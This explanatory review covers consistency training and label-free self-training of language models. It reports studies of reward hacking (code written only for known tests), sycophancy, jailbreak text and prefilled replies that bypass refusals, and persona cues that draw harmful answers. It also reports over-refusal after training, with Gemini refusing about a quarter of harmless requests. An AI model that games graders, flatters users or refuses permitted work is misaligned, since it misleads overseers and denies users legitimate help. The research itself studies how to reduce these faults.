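Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with separate runs for sycophancy and for harmful requests. The harmful requests included added text meant to bypass the model's refusals. The table gives results for two of the models, and its last two columns each average two test sets.

| Model | Training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Complied with harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
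|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 79.5% | 14.7% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 80.1% | 47.5% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 89.2% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 86.7% | 38.1% | 88.3% |

Both methods made Gemma much less sycophantic, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose slightly. Gemini, which was already hard to sway, improved less. BCT was far better than ACT at stopping harmful answers, but after BCT, Gemini refused about a quarter of the harmless test requests. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because all 191 requests in the two test sets were written to look harmful.

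The choice of training data probably explains many of the unnecessary refusals. For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases in which the model refused the clean prompt but complied with the cued one. Every target was therefore a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have a low loss. This is close to the constant solution that ruined MedGemma's paraphrase training. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with proper answers would reduce these refusals, but they left such data out to compare the methods without it.

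Training on a model's own current responses also helps preserve its accuracy on other tasks. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on old GPT-3.5 responses to reduce sycophancy, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, it was 89.1%.

The researchers filtered the data because both methods rely on the model behaving well on clean prompts. They write that training without a filter could make a model consistently unsafe.

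### Training models that already have a fault

Africa and Mani tested what happens when that assumption fails. They deliberately gave open models one of four faults, applied consistency training, and measured the fault before and after:

- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that works only for the known test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
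- **Spurious correlation:** the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** the model trains on about 20 divisor problems in which it confirms a user's correct answer, and then also confirms incorrect ones.

The seven models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GPT-OSS families. Africa and Mani ran the experiments with five random seeds on the smaller models and one seed on the two largest.

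BCT and ACT were two of the seven training methods. The other five used pseudo-labels. One kept the most probable of three answers, and another kept the answer that a separate model ranked highest. A third kept an answer only if it matched the model's answer in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning. In the fourth, the model revised its own draft, and in the fifth, it scored its answer and added the score to the label.

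| Induced fault | Average rate before | Runs | Runs in which the fault fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 160 | 115 (72%) |
| Reward hacking | 76% | 175 | 111 (63%) |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 173 | 86 (50%) |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 174 | 43 (25%) |

These runs add up to 682, but the paper gives a total of 602. The lower total seems to include only 80 runs for BCT and ACT combined, while the tables list 80 for each.

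Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training tends to reduce some faults and strengthen others. The table supports this, but less firmly than their significance tests suggest. The tests treat all runs as independent, but the 174 sycophancy runs started from only about 27 faulty models, each put through several methods. The count also doesn't distinguish faults that grew from faults that stayed the same. The average changes across the five labelling methods were modest. Reward hacking fell by 9.1 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 1.8, while sycophancy rose by 4.2.

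### Whether selecting answers causes the change

A natural explanation is that these methods select the wrong answers to train on. Africa and Mani state this as a proposition about methods that draw $k$ answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the chance that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault, and let $S_{(k)}$ be the highest of the $k$ scores. Then

$$P(\text{kept answer shows the fault}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big]$$

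Drawing more answers tends to raise the highest score. If high-scoring answers have the fault more often than other answers, selection makes it more common among the labels than in the model's ordinary answers, and a larger $k$ strengthens this effect. Selection makes the fault rarer among the labels if high-scoring answers have it less often.

Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A single answer drawn at random shows the fault 50% of the time. Keeping the highest-scoring of three answers raises this to 57.5% (0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4), because at least one of the three gets a high score 87.5% of the time. If the fault were equally common in both groups, selection would not change how often it appears.

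The measured curves are close to this last case. In most combinations of method, model and fault that Africa and Mani examined, the rate of the fault varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores. The rate of reward hacking in one 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 47 to 56%, so selection alone could have moved the average by only about 5 points. Reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B also fell by 15 to 22 points when they used a single answer with no selection, and increasing $k$ didn't steadily improve the results. Selection therefore can't be the main reason reward hacking fell.

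A control experiment supports the same conclusion. In greedy self-training, the model writes one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, and trains on that answer without any scoring. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, much as the other methods did. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, whereas it rose by about 4 points under the labelling methods.

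Africa and Mani take this last difference as evidence that selection and similar steps drive the rise in sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with their own curves, which are nearly flat for sycophancy too. The difference from greedy self-training was statistically significant for only one of the five methods (p = 0.042), and five such comparisons would produce at least one result that strong by chance 19% of the time. Most of the methods also sampled their answers at random while the control did not, which could account for part of the gap.

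For the other faults, Africa and Mani propose that the labels as a whole differ from what the model would ordinarily write, and that this shift changes its behaviour. They define the shift as the KL divergence from the labels to the model's own answers:

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of labels and $\pi$ is the faulty model. Some shift of this kind seems necessary, because training on unfiltered samples at a temperature of 1 would leave the model unchanged on average. Greedy answers differ from such samples by leaving out everything but the model's first choice. But Africa and Mani report no measurements of $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ that would show whether larger shifts bring larger changes.

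The paper's most direct test was to replace some of the labels with another model's. Reward hacking fell further with labels from an 8-billion-parameter model, and less with labels from a 70-billion-parameter model. The source of the labels may well matter, but the numbers can't be right as printed, because the paper reports a fall of 39 points from a starting rate of 23%. Elsewhere it gives a starting rate of about 76% for the same kind of model.

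Africa and Mani suggest that the training affected reward hacking and sycophancy differently because reward hacking takes many unstable forms, while sycophancy is a single stable habit. Sycophantic answers mostly followed one template of validation and praise. Labels from a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is indirect evidence, since it measures how two models differ rather than how stable one model's behaviour is. On the two largest models, reward hacking fell in none of ten runs and rose by 23 points on average, perhaps because larger models hack more consistently.

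### Why two papers disagree about sycophancy

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in most of Irpan and colleagues' tests, but Africa and Mani found the opposite. Each entry in this table covers 20 runs.

| Induced fault | ACT: runs with a fall | ACT: average change | BCT: runs with a fall | BCT: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% | −55.2 points | 95% | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.2 points | 95% | −17.5 points |
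| Spurious correlation | 30% | +9.5 points | 70% | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 points | 35% | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts are usually sound, so copying those answers helped. Africa and Mani had already made their models sycophantic, so even the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. We would expect this from the BCT loss, which moves behaviour on cued prompts toward behaviour on clean ones.

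However, the explanation doesn't fit their example very well. The clean prompt is a question about the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no answer from the user, so the model has nothing to agree with. Copying its answer to that prompt should reduce sycophancy, unless the model also gets the plain problem wrong.

Damage to the models could explain part of the pattern. After BCT and ACT, they averaged 25.7% and 28.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% after the labelling methods. A model that can no longer solve tasks will also exploit fewer of them, which would look like a fall in reward hacking. In the sycophancy test, the judge could record only that the model agreed with the user or corrected the user, so a muddled reply might well have counted as agreement. The paper's tables contradict each other on MMLU scores for the labelling methods, so the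 possible damage is a reason for caution, not an established cause. The training also seems to have taken its targets from the model as it changed, rather than from the fixed original model as Irpan and colleagues did, so the targets could have drifted along with the model's errors.

Results for the five labelling methods fit the starting-model explanation better. The methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training to follow instructions, but changed it by only −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani credit RLHF with protecting the instruction-tuned version. But the average rise across the five smaller models was 4.2 points. If the models count equally, nearly all of that rise comes from the base Llama model, and the other three models averaged a rise of only about half a point. Two of those three, Gemma-2-9B and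 Mistral-7B, also seem to be base models, so instruction tuning may not explain the difference.

Entrenchment is therefore possible through a clear mechanism, and the experiments include at least one strong case of it, but they don't show that consistency training generally makes deployed chatbots more sycophantic. The practical lesson for developers is to check how the model behaves on clean prompts before training it to copy that behavior, and to test for faults again afterward. Reducing the targeted fault is not enough, because other faults can get worse. On a separate test of forbidden requests, Africa and Mani found that harmful compliance rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

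### Other layers and other cues

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two more internal targets, attention and feed-forward activity. In each layer, attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. On sycophancy, averaged over five models, matching attention cut the excess rate of wrong suggested answers to about 2% of its original level, and matching feed-forward activity cut it to 19%. Both did better than BCT.

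Results on new kinds of cue were more mixed. In one test, a list of harmless biographical facts at the start of the prompt led a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer as though it were the person described. Gautam and colleagues trained the model on facts about Hitler and tested it on 24 harmful and 20 benign figures. A judge model scored the answers to two moral questions from 0 to 100, with 100 being the best.

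| Training | Adopted harmful persona | Score with harmful persona | Adopted benign persona | Score with benign persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Feed-forward | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| Attention | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

BCT removed the danger completely, but the model also stopped answering as Marie Curie or Shakespeare. The result was the same when the training used facts about Gandhi instead, so the model had learned to ignore biographical context in general, not just that of dictators. This would be a fault in some uses, such as a history lesson that relied on such context, although nobody in the test explicitly asked the model to play a part.

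The feed-forward method had a clearer drawback, since scores with benign personas fell from 90 to 60. The model scored exactly 60 with all 20 benign figures and exactly 100 with all 24 harmful ones. A model that only ignored the biographies would have scored the same with both groups, so something else must have changed as well. Identical scores for people as different as Mozart and Rosa Parks suggest that the model was giving much the same answers each time.

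Training on internal targets can also fail because it compares the wrong part of the text. In another attack, an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. These words come after the prompt, and a language model processes each token using only earlier ones, so its internal record of the prompt is the same with or without the attack. An internal loss on the prompt therefore gives no training signal. BCT compares predictions in the reply, and it removed the attack's effect on harmful requests.

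Making a model more stable can reduce one problem but worsen another. After users repeatedly reject its answers, Gemma 3 27B starts to write text that resembles distress. BCT reduced the average rating of this apparent distress from 4.50 to 0.54 on a 10-point scale, but the trained model complied with 87% of harmful requests, up from 49%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. The three internal methods made the apparent distress worse.

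Benefits also carried over in some cases. BCT on harmful requests cut the sycophancy measure to 42% of its original level, although the training examples contained no sycophancy. Oddly, the same training hardly changed compliance with harmful requests (49% before, 51% after). Irpan and colleagues had cut one measure of such compliance from 76% to 11% on the same model. The two groups used different training data and attacks, so success against one set of attacks evidently doesn't guarantee success against another.

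### Correct suggestions and varied answers

The user's suggestion was wrong in all these sycophancy tests, so a model could pass by weighing suggestions carefully, ignoring them, or always choosing a different answer. To avoid training models to always choose a different answer, Chua and colleagues picked the training suggestions at random, so that some were correct. This teaches the model that suggestions carry no information, so a knowledgeable user's correct answer should lose its influence too.

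They found one sign of such over-correction. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, such as copying a text with its errors intact. General instruction-following did not decline, as long as the training data included ordinary instructions. Irpan and colleagues likewise warn that their models may have learned to ignore too much, and say that their tests were not exhaustive.

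There is even less evidence on variety. Irpan and colleagues noticed that Gemini gave more explanatory refusals after ACT than after BCT, and guessed that BCT lowers the entropy of responses because it trains on specific wording, but they did not measure the entropy. If the targets are sampled at a temperature of 1, the BCT loss gives no reason to expect lower entropy, but training on a single saved response per prompt could still lower it in practice.

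In the one relevant measurement, Chua and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten paraphrases of each question and calculated the entropy of its answers across them. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training, about what two equally common answers would give, and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training. Learning to ignore a user's suggestion did not make the model's answers more consistent when questions were reworded.

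## Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself

BCT takes its training targets from the model's answers to a cleaner prompt. Majority-vote training samples the model's answers to the same question several times and chooses the target only by which final answer is most common.

### The training loop and its early gains

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which aims to improve a model on the problems it is given, without an answer key. The model usually writes 64 solutions to a problem, and a majority vote selects the most common answer. Half of the solutions are then used in a GRPO update that rewards those that agree with that answer. The updated model writes new solutions, and the process repeats.

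The first gains were large. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Test | Untrained, one answer | Untrained, vote of 16 | After TTRL, one answer |
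|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 73.0% |

On the two competitions, the trained model did no better than a vote among 16 answers from the untrained one. Training had mostly taught it to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting. This is still useful, because the vote used 37 times as many tokens per question.

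On MATH-500 the trained model beat the vote by 8 points, so something else must have improved too. Training on the AIME problems alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 65.5%, and since this can't have taught the model MATH-500 answers, part of the gain is general. One likely source is learning to finish in the required format, and He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes early gains to this.

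### Gains that turn into losses

He and colleagues ran the loop for much longer and on more data. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes as labels and once with the true answers. They tracked accuracy on three sets of competition problems and how often the majority vote gave the same reward as the true answer would have.

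At first, the model trained on votes did as well as the one trained on true answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The team varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable choices combined, the model collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

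They conclude that collapse is inevitable and depends on the model rather than the engineering. Their comparison of other models is better evidence that collapse depends on the model than that it is inevitable. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a Qwen model of the same size that had already learned from another model's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. That model might still have collapsed with more training. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model avoided immediate collapse but still declined late in training.

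The time to collapse may help predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on true answers. He et al. define it as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%, and they found that models that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training. Measuring it takes no labels and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs. However, the evidence comes from only seven models, and in the fastest version of the test, three collapsed at steps 14 to 22 and four at steps 112 to 195. A difference between these two groups could produce most of the correlation.

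### Short answers, repetition and one answer for everything

Majority voting is one of several rewards that need no labels. In one study, He and colleagues compared it with four others that use the model's own probabilities. The failures follow from each reward's formula.

The simplest of these rewards is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. Because longer responses tend to score lower, the model learned to write very short answers.

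Two other rewards increase as the average entropy per token falls. Averaging removes the advantage of short answers, but it lets a model raise its reward by padding. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 800 tokens, each with an entropy of 0.01, the average drops to about 0.11, although the solution is no better. Models trained on these rewards filled their responses with repetition.

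Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions far from uniform, declined more gradually and did not collapse within one pass through the data, but longer training seems to make them collapse too. When Ye and colleagues trained for ten passes, self-certainty also ended in repetition, and majority voting ended in trivial answers that agreed almost perfectly and were almost never correct. The number of different final answers in a batch shrank until the model gave the same answer to every problem, which is again the constant solution.

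Ye and colleagues also found where in the response this happens. They measured the KL divergence from the original model separately for the tokens of the final answer and for the reasoning before them. Under majority voting, it rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. This may also explain why a KL penalty gives so little protection, since a few answer tokens add little to the total over a long response.

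Their remedy, outcome masking, leaves the answer tokens out of the update. The reward still depends on agreement, but training can raise it only by changing the reasoning. The model stayed stable for all ten passes with this mask and collapsed again without it. With partial masking, training was stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, declined gradually at a half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

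### Why small problem sets are safer

He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each and found that the threshold for collapse lies between 128 and 512 problems. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did. Training on the 40 problems of one AMC set, which is how people would use TTRL in practice, raised accuracy both on those problems and on AIME.

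The model trained on 32 problems did reach near-total agreement on them, but without one bad habit spreading to everything else. He et al. suggest that it learned isolated facts about a few problems instead of changing its general behaviour. In support, they report that its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 after 600 steps, about half the value for the model trained on 512 problems. A factor of two seems small for such different outcomes. The sharp threshold is better explained by Ding's account, in which a larger number of problems jointly amplify a shared bias.

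The researchers trained the same model on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy reward instead of voting. In 22 runs, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. In the other three, the answer flipped, and the flips seem to depend on which sample earned the highest reward. Where that sample was usually right, an initially wrong answer became right. In one case, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong, and an initially correct answer became wrong.

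The finding that training on wrong answers can correct answers elsewhere comes partly from a small test. The team trained the model separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, then tested it on two others. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems whose answers had flipped to correct when the model trained on them directly, so almost any sharpening would have helped. Two problems picked at random would have been a fairer test.

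A larger experiment is more convincing. It trained the model on only 32 problems from the full set, chosen because the model's majority answer to them was almost always wrong. The majority answers used as labels matched the true answer once or twice in the first steps and never after step 100. Accuracy on AIME and AMC still rose. Since the labels were wrong, the improvement must have come from something the problems have in common, such as the answer format or a general tendency to commit to the most likely answer. A control run that rewarded only correct formatting could separate these two explanations.

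### How correct answers disappear

Average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse on many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each problem separately through TTRL on three models. On 44.5% of problems overall, the model could already find the answer, and training only made it more reliable. The model got worse on another 21.6% and went from failing to solving on just 0.7%.

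That ratio of 31 to 1 makes the harm look worse than it is. On MATH-500, the share of problems that got worse was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, so the weakest model accounts for most of the declines. Many of these declines must also have been partial. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, and even if all the other problems had ended at 100%, the ones that got worse would still average about 11%. The count of solved problems also leaves out improvement on problems that the model already solved some of the time, which is where TTRL gains most.

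The more important finding is that a model can lose the right answer as its majority answers settle. Lin and colleagues track this with the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples early in training, when the flip rate was high, and 3.3% once it had collapsed. They call the early phase the extinction window because problems that the model started getting wrong afterwards rarely recovered.

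"Extinction" is a little strong for a rate of 3.3%. If that rate held on every problem, a set of 32 samples would include at least one right answer about two-thirds of the time. A program that checks solutions could find that answer, but a vote would almost never select it.

Ye and colleagues applied majority-vote training and their masked version to three models on five mathematics tests, and their results show the trade-off. The table averages these results over the tests. "Any answer right" means that at least one sampled answer was correct, out of 4, 8 or 16 depending on the test.

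| Model | Measure | Before | Majority vote | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | One answer right | 27.3% | 38.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Any answer right | 49.6% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | One answer right | 27.6% | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Any answer right | 46.3% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One answer right | 29.7% | 46.9% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Any answer right | 56.8% | 52.2% | 55.2% |

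In every model, voting raised the chance that a single answer was right and lowered the chance that at least one of several answers was. The paper describes Llama's result as a fall in average accuracy, but that average combines both measures, and single-answer accuracy rose by more than 5 points. Masking kept most of the answers that voting lost, and on Qwen3-1.7B it raised both measures above their starting values.

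### How early the winner is fixed

Hwang and colleagues studied the same process on multiple-choice questions with ten options, which a model answers with a single letter. They counted a question as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and no other letter later became more probable than the one that had reached 95%.

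The winner is usually settled well before that point. In the simulations of two close leaders, the lead had changed for the last time in 90% of runs long before a typical run reached 95%. After that, training only widened the gap.

They could also forecast the winner before training began. For each question, they measured how a small update to one letter's score would change the others, and then simulated the votes. On 2,002 runs with an uncertain outcome, these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.149. A statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes afterwards scored about 0.22, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Since the forecast needs no labels, a developer could use it to find the questions whose outcome is still uncertain and use a limited number of labels on those.

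The first leader wins less often when questions share parameters. It won 83% of the time when each question was trained alone, but 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions trained together. Updates to other questions therefore roughly doubled its losses, from about 17% to 32%.

This helps make sense of an odd result in Lin and colleagues. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or getting worse at, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none by the final third of training. A model that only strengthened its first majority on each problem would not lose those answers. Interference between problems could cause the loss, although Hwang and colleagues tested only single-letter answers, without a KL penalty, and long written solutions may behave differently.

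### Confidence without accuracy

If the share of samples that agree is treated as a model's confidence, calibration got worse in several of these experiments. The clearest case is the run by He and colleagues on 32 problems where the leading answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the samples before training. After training, agreement approached 100%, and the leading answer was wrong on every problem. This case is extreme by design, since they chose the problems for their wrong answers.

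Hwang and Hwang used a more balanced set of 128 problems from MATH-500. Before training, the majority answer was right on half of them. Among the problems where the leading answer had less than 90% of the samples before training, 66 to 79%, depending on the random seed, had one answer with at least 95% of the samples after 200 steps of TTRL. Over the whole set, the majority answer was right no more often than before.

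Single-answer accuracy did rise, from 35.4% to 48.1%, because the model now gave its majority answer nearly every time. A user who asks once is better off, but agreement between repeated answers is a poor guide to whether those answers are right.

### Checking answers with tools

The most direct fix is to use evidence from outside the model. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues use a second language model to turn each solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one.

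Suppose a wrong answer has 30 votes and the right one has 10, and each solution that passes the check counts as five votes. If six of the ten correct solutions pass and none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins 34 to 30. If three of the wrong solutions also pass, the wrong answer wins 42 to 34. The result therefore depends heavily on the checker's accuracy, which was about 73% in the experiment. With accuracy that low, discarding every solution that failed worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed.

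The method beat ordinary TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and test, with an average gain of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. The largest gain was on AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.8% to 20.8%. Some of the gain remained when the model checked its own solutions (16.7% on the same test), so the second model's knowledge does not explain all of it.

Checking improved accuracy far more on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. The solver can establish whether an answer fits the puzzle, which is almost as good as having the answer key. In mathematics, the program follows the solution's own reasoning, so it should catch arithmetic errors more easily than mistakes in setting up the problem.

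He and colleagues tested a related idea on number puzzles, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. A combination is hard to find but can be checked with a line of arithmetic, and they had the model check its own answers. Its judgments became less accurate around step 200, as though it was learning to produce wrong answers that passed its own check, and then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned model's success rate rose from about 60% to over 80%. The version without instruction tuning improved with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

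None of this helps when no sample contains the right answer, or when there is no way to check the answer, as is usually the case with forecasts and advice.

### Weighing the reasoning behind a vote

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tries to recover correct minority answers without any outside check. The method links solutions that reach the same answer. A link is stronger if the two solutions have similarly worded reasoning and if the model gave both a high probability. An iterative procedure then shifts weight toward the group whose members are most strongly linked to one another. It starts with equal weight on every solution, so larger groups have an initial advantage.

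They work out when a smaller group can win. If $n$ solutions give the right answer, $m$ give a wrong one, and $c$ is the strength of the links within each group, the right answer wins only if

$$c_{\text{right}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\; c_{\text{wrong}}$$

With 8 right and 24 wrong solutions, the links among the right ones must be 3.3 times as strong as those among the wrong ones for the right answer to win. Under the paper's settings and measure of similarity, the strongest possible link is only about 1.8 times as strong as the weakest, so similar reasoning alone can't make the right answer win.

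Weighting by the model's confidence has to lower the threshold the rest of the way. In their data, correct solutions were more probable than wrong ones by enough to multiply the threshold by about 0.29, which lowers it from 3.3 to just under 1 and lets the minority of 8 win. But this works only where the model is more confident when it is right. Where it is more confident in a shared mistake, the same weighting makes the mistake harder to overturn.

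Across 42 combinations of model and test, CoRE improved on the untrained models by 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Voting weighted by confidence, without the links, gained 1.2 points less than CoRE, almost the same as majority voting.

An average advantage of 1.3 points is small, and the detailed results make it less certain. CoRE's largest win over majority voting was 7.5 points, on a set of graduate-level science questions, but the simpler confidence-weighted vote did even better with the same model (36.2% against 28.7%). With Qwen3-8B, CoRE lost to majority voting by 4.6 points on the same questions. On the two harder subsets of MATH-500, where CoRE does best, the reported spread between random seeds is identical for two different models under all four methods. This is very unlikely to be chance, so one of the tables probably contains an error.

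### Keeping minority answers in the samples

A more modest aim is to stop correct answers from vanishing and leave the choice among them to something else. Hwang and Hwang tested their bonus for rare answers on the 128 MATH-500 problems, with a coefficient slightly above the threshold they predicted from theory. The bonus prevented collapse in all six runs. After 200 steps, the model had settled on one answer for at most 1.9% of the problems, compared with 66% or more without the bonus.

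| Measure | Before training | TTRL | TTRL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer right (pass@1) | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Any of 32 right (pass@32) | At least about 60% | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a scoring model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The "about 60%" figure follows from the row below it, because the scoring model can pick a right answer only if there is one among the answers it scores. Ordinary TTRL therefore removed right answers that the untrained model could produce, and the bonus kept them.

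The bonus also removed nearly all of the benefit to someone who asks once, leaving the model at 36.5%, barely better than before training. For someone who draws 32 answers and has a good way to choose among them, the untrained model was the best of the three. The bonus prevents damage in this experiment, but it doesn't make the training worth doing. The trade-off could be better on an easier set, because these problems were chosen so that half of the first majorities were wrong, which made them harder than usual for TTRL.

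Lin and colleagues tried to get both benefits by acting only while the majority is changing. Their method, TTRL-Guard, lowers the reward on problems with a high flip rate and gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested problem has settled, the method skips many of the updates on that problem. Average accuracy over four tests was higher than with TTRL by 5.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 3.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.1 for Qwen3-4B. On Llama, the share of problems that got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

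The flip rate gives a warning without needing labels, but it falls in the same way whether a model settles on a right or wrong answer. The quarter-vote rule also protects a popular wrong runner-up but not a correct answer with 10 of 64 votes. Accordingly, Lin and colleagues find that the method works best on problems the model gets right 30 to 70% of the time. On problems it almost never solves, there are few correct answers to protect.

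## Measurements of variety and calibration in trained models

A chatbot can phrase every reply differently and still make the same point. Whether training has reduced a model's variety therefore depends on what researchers count as a difference between two answers.

### Four ways to measure variety

Researchers can measure variety in wording by counting the distinct words and short phrases in a set of answers. To measure variety in meaning, they usually use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Where a program can check answers, researchers can count distinct correct solutions instead. For questions of opinion, they can compare a model's answers with those of a human population. *Distributional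 Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that when people's values differ, a homogeneous model inevitably favours one part of the human distribution.

An invented example shows how these measures can give conflicting results. Four models each answer "Name a Spanish-speaking country worth visiting" ten times. Among people, 60% say Spain and 40% say Mexico. The last column gives the share of each model's answers that would have to change to match that split.

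| Hypothetical model | Its ten answers | Different wordings | Different countries | Different correct countries | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spain, in ten different sentences | 10 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| B | "Spain" five times, "Mexico" five times | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| C | "Spain" four times, six wrong countries once each | 7 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| D | "Spain", "Mexico", "Peru", "Chile" and "Cuba" twice each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 60% |

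Each measure ranks a different model first. Model C looks varied mainly because it makes many different mistakes. Model D gives the most correct answers, but its answers are far from those people give.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that the right measure of variety depends on the task. Two solutions to a mathematics problem should reach the same answer but may use different strategies, while two stories should differ in plot or setting. They asked 11 people whether the two replies in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Embedding distance had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the majority verdict overall, but only 0.43 on questions with one right answer. Language models used as judges did better, at 0.90 to 0.94, when given the kind of difference that mattered for the task. On creative writing, two of the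 three judge models did worse than embeddings, though each type of task had only 15 pairs.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning on reference summaries and then by RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

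After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in both wording and embeddings. A third measure, which counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful change. RLHF also improved quality. When GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, it preferred the RLHF model's more often than the fine-tuned model's, even for news articles unlike the training posts.

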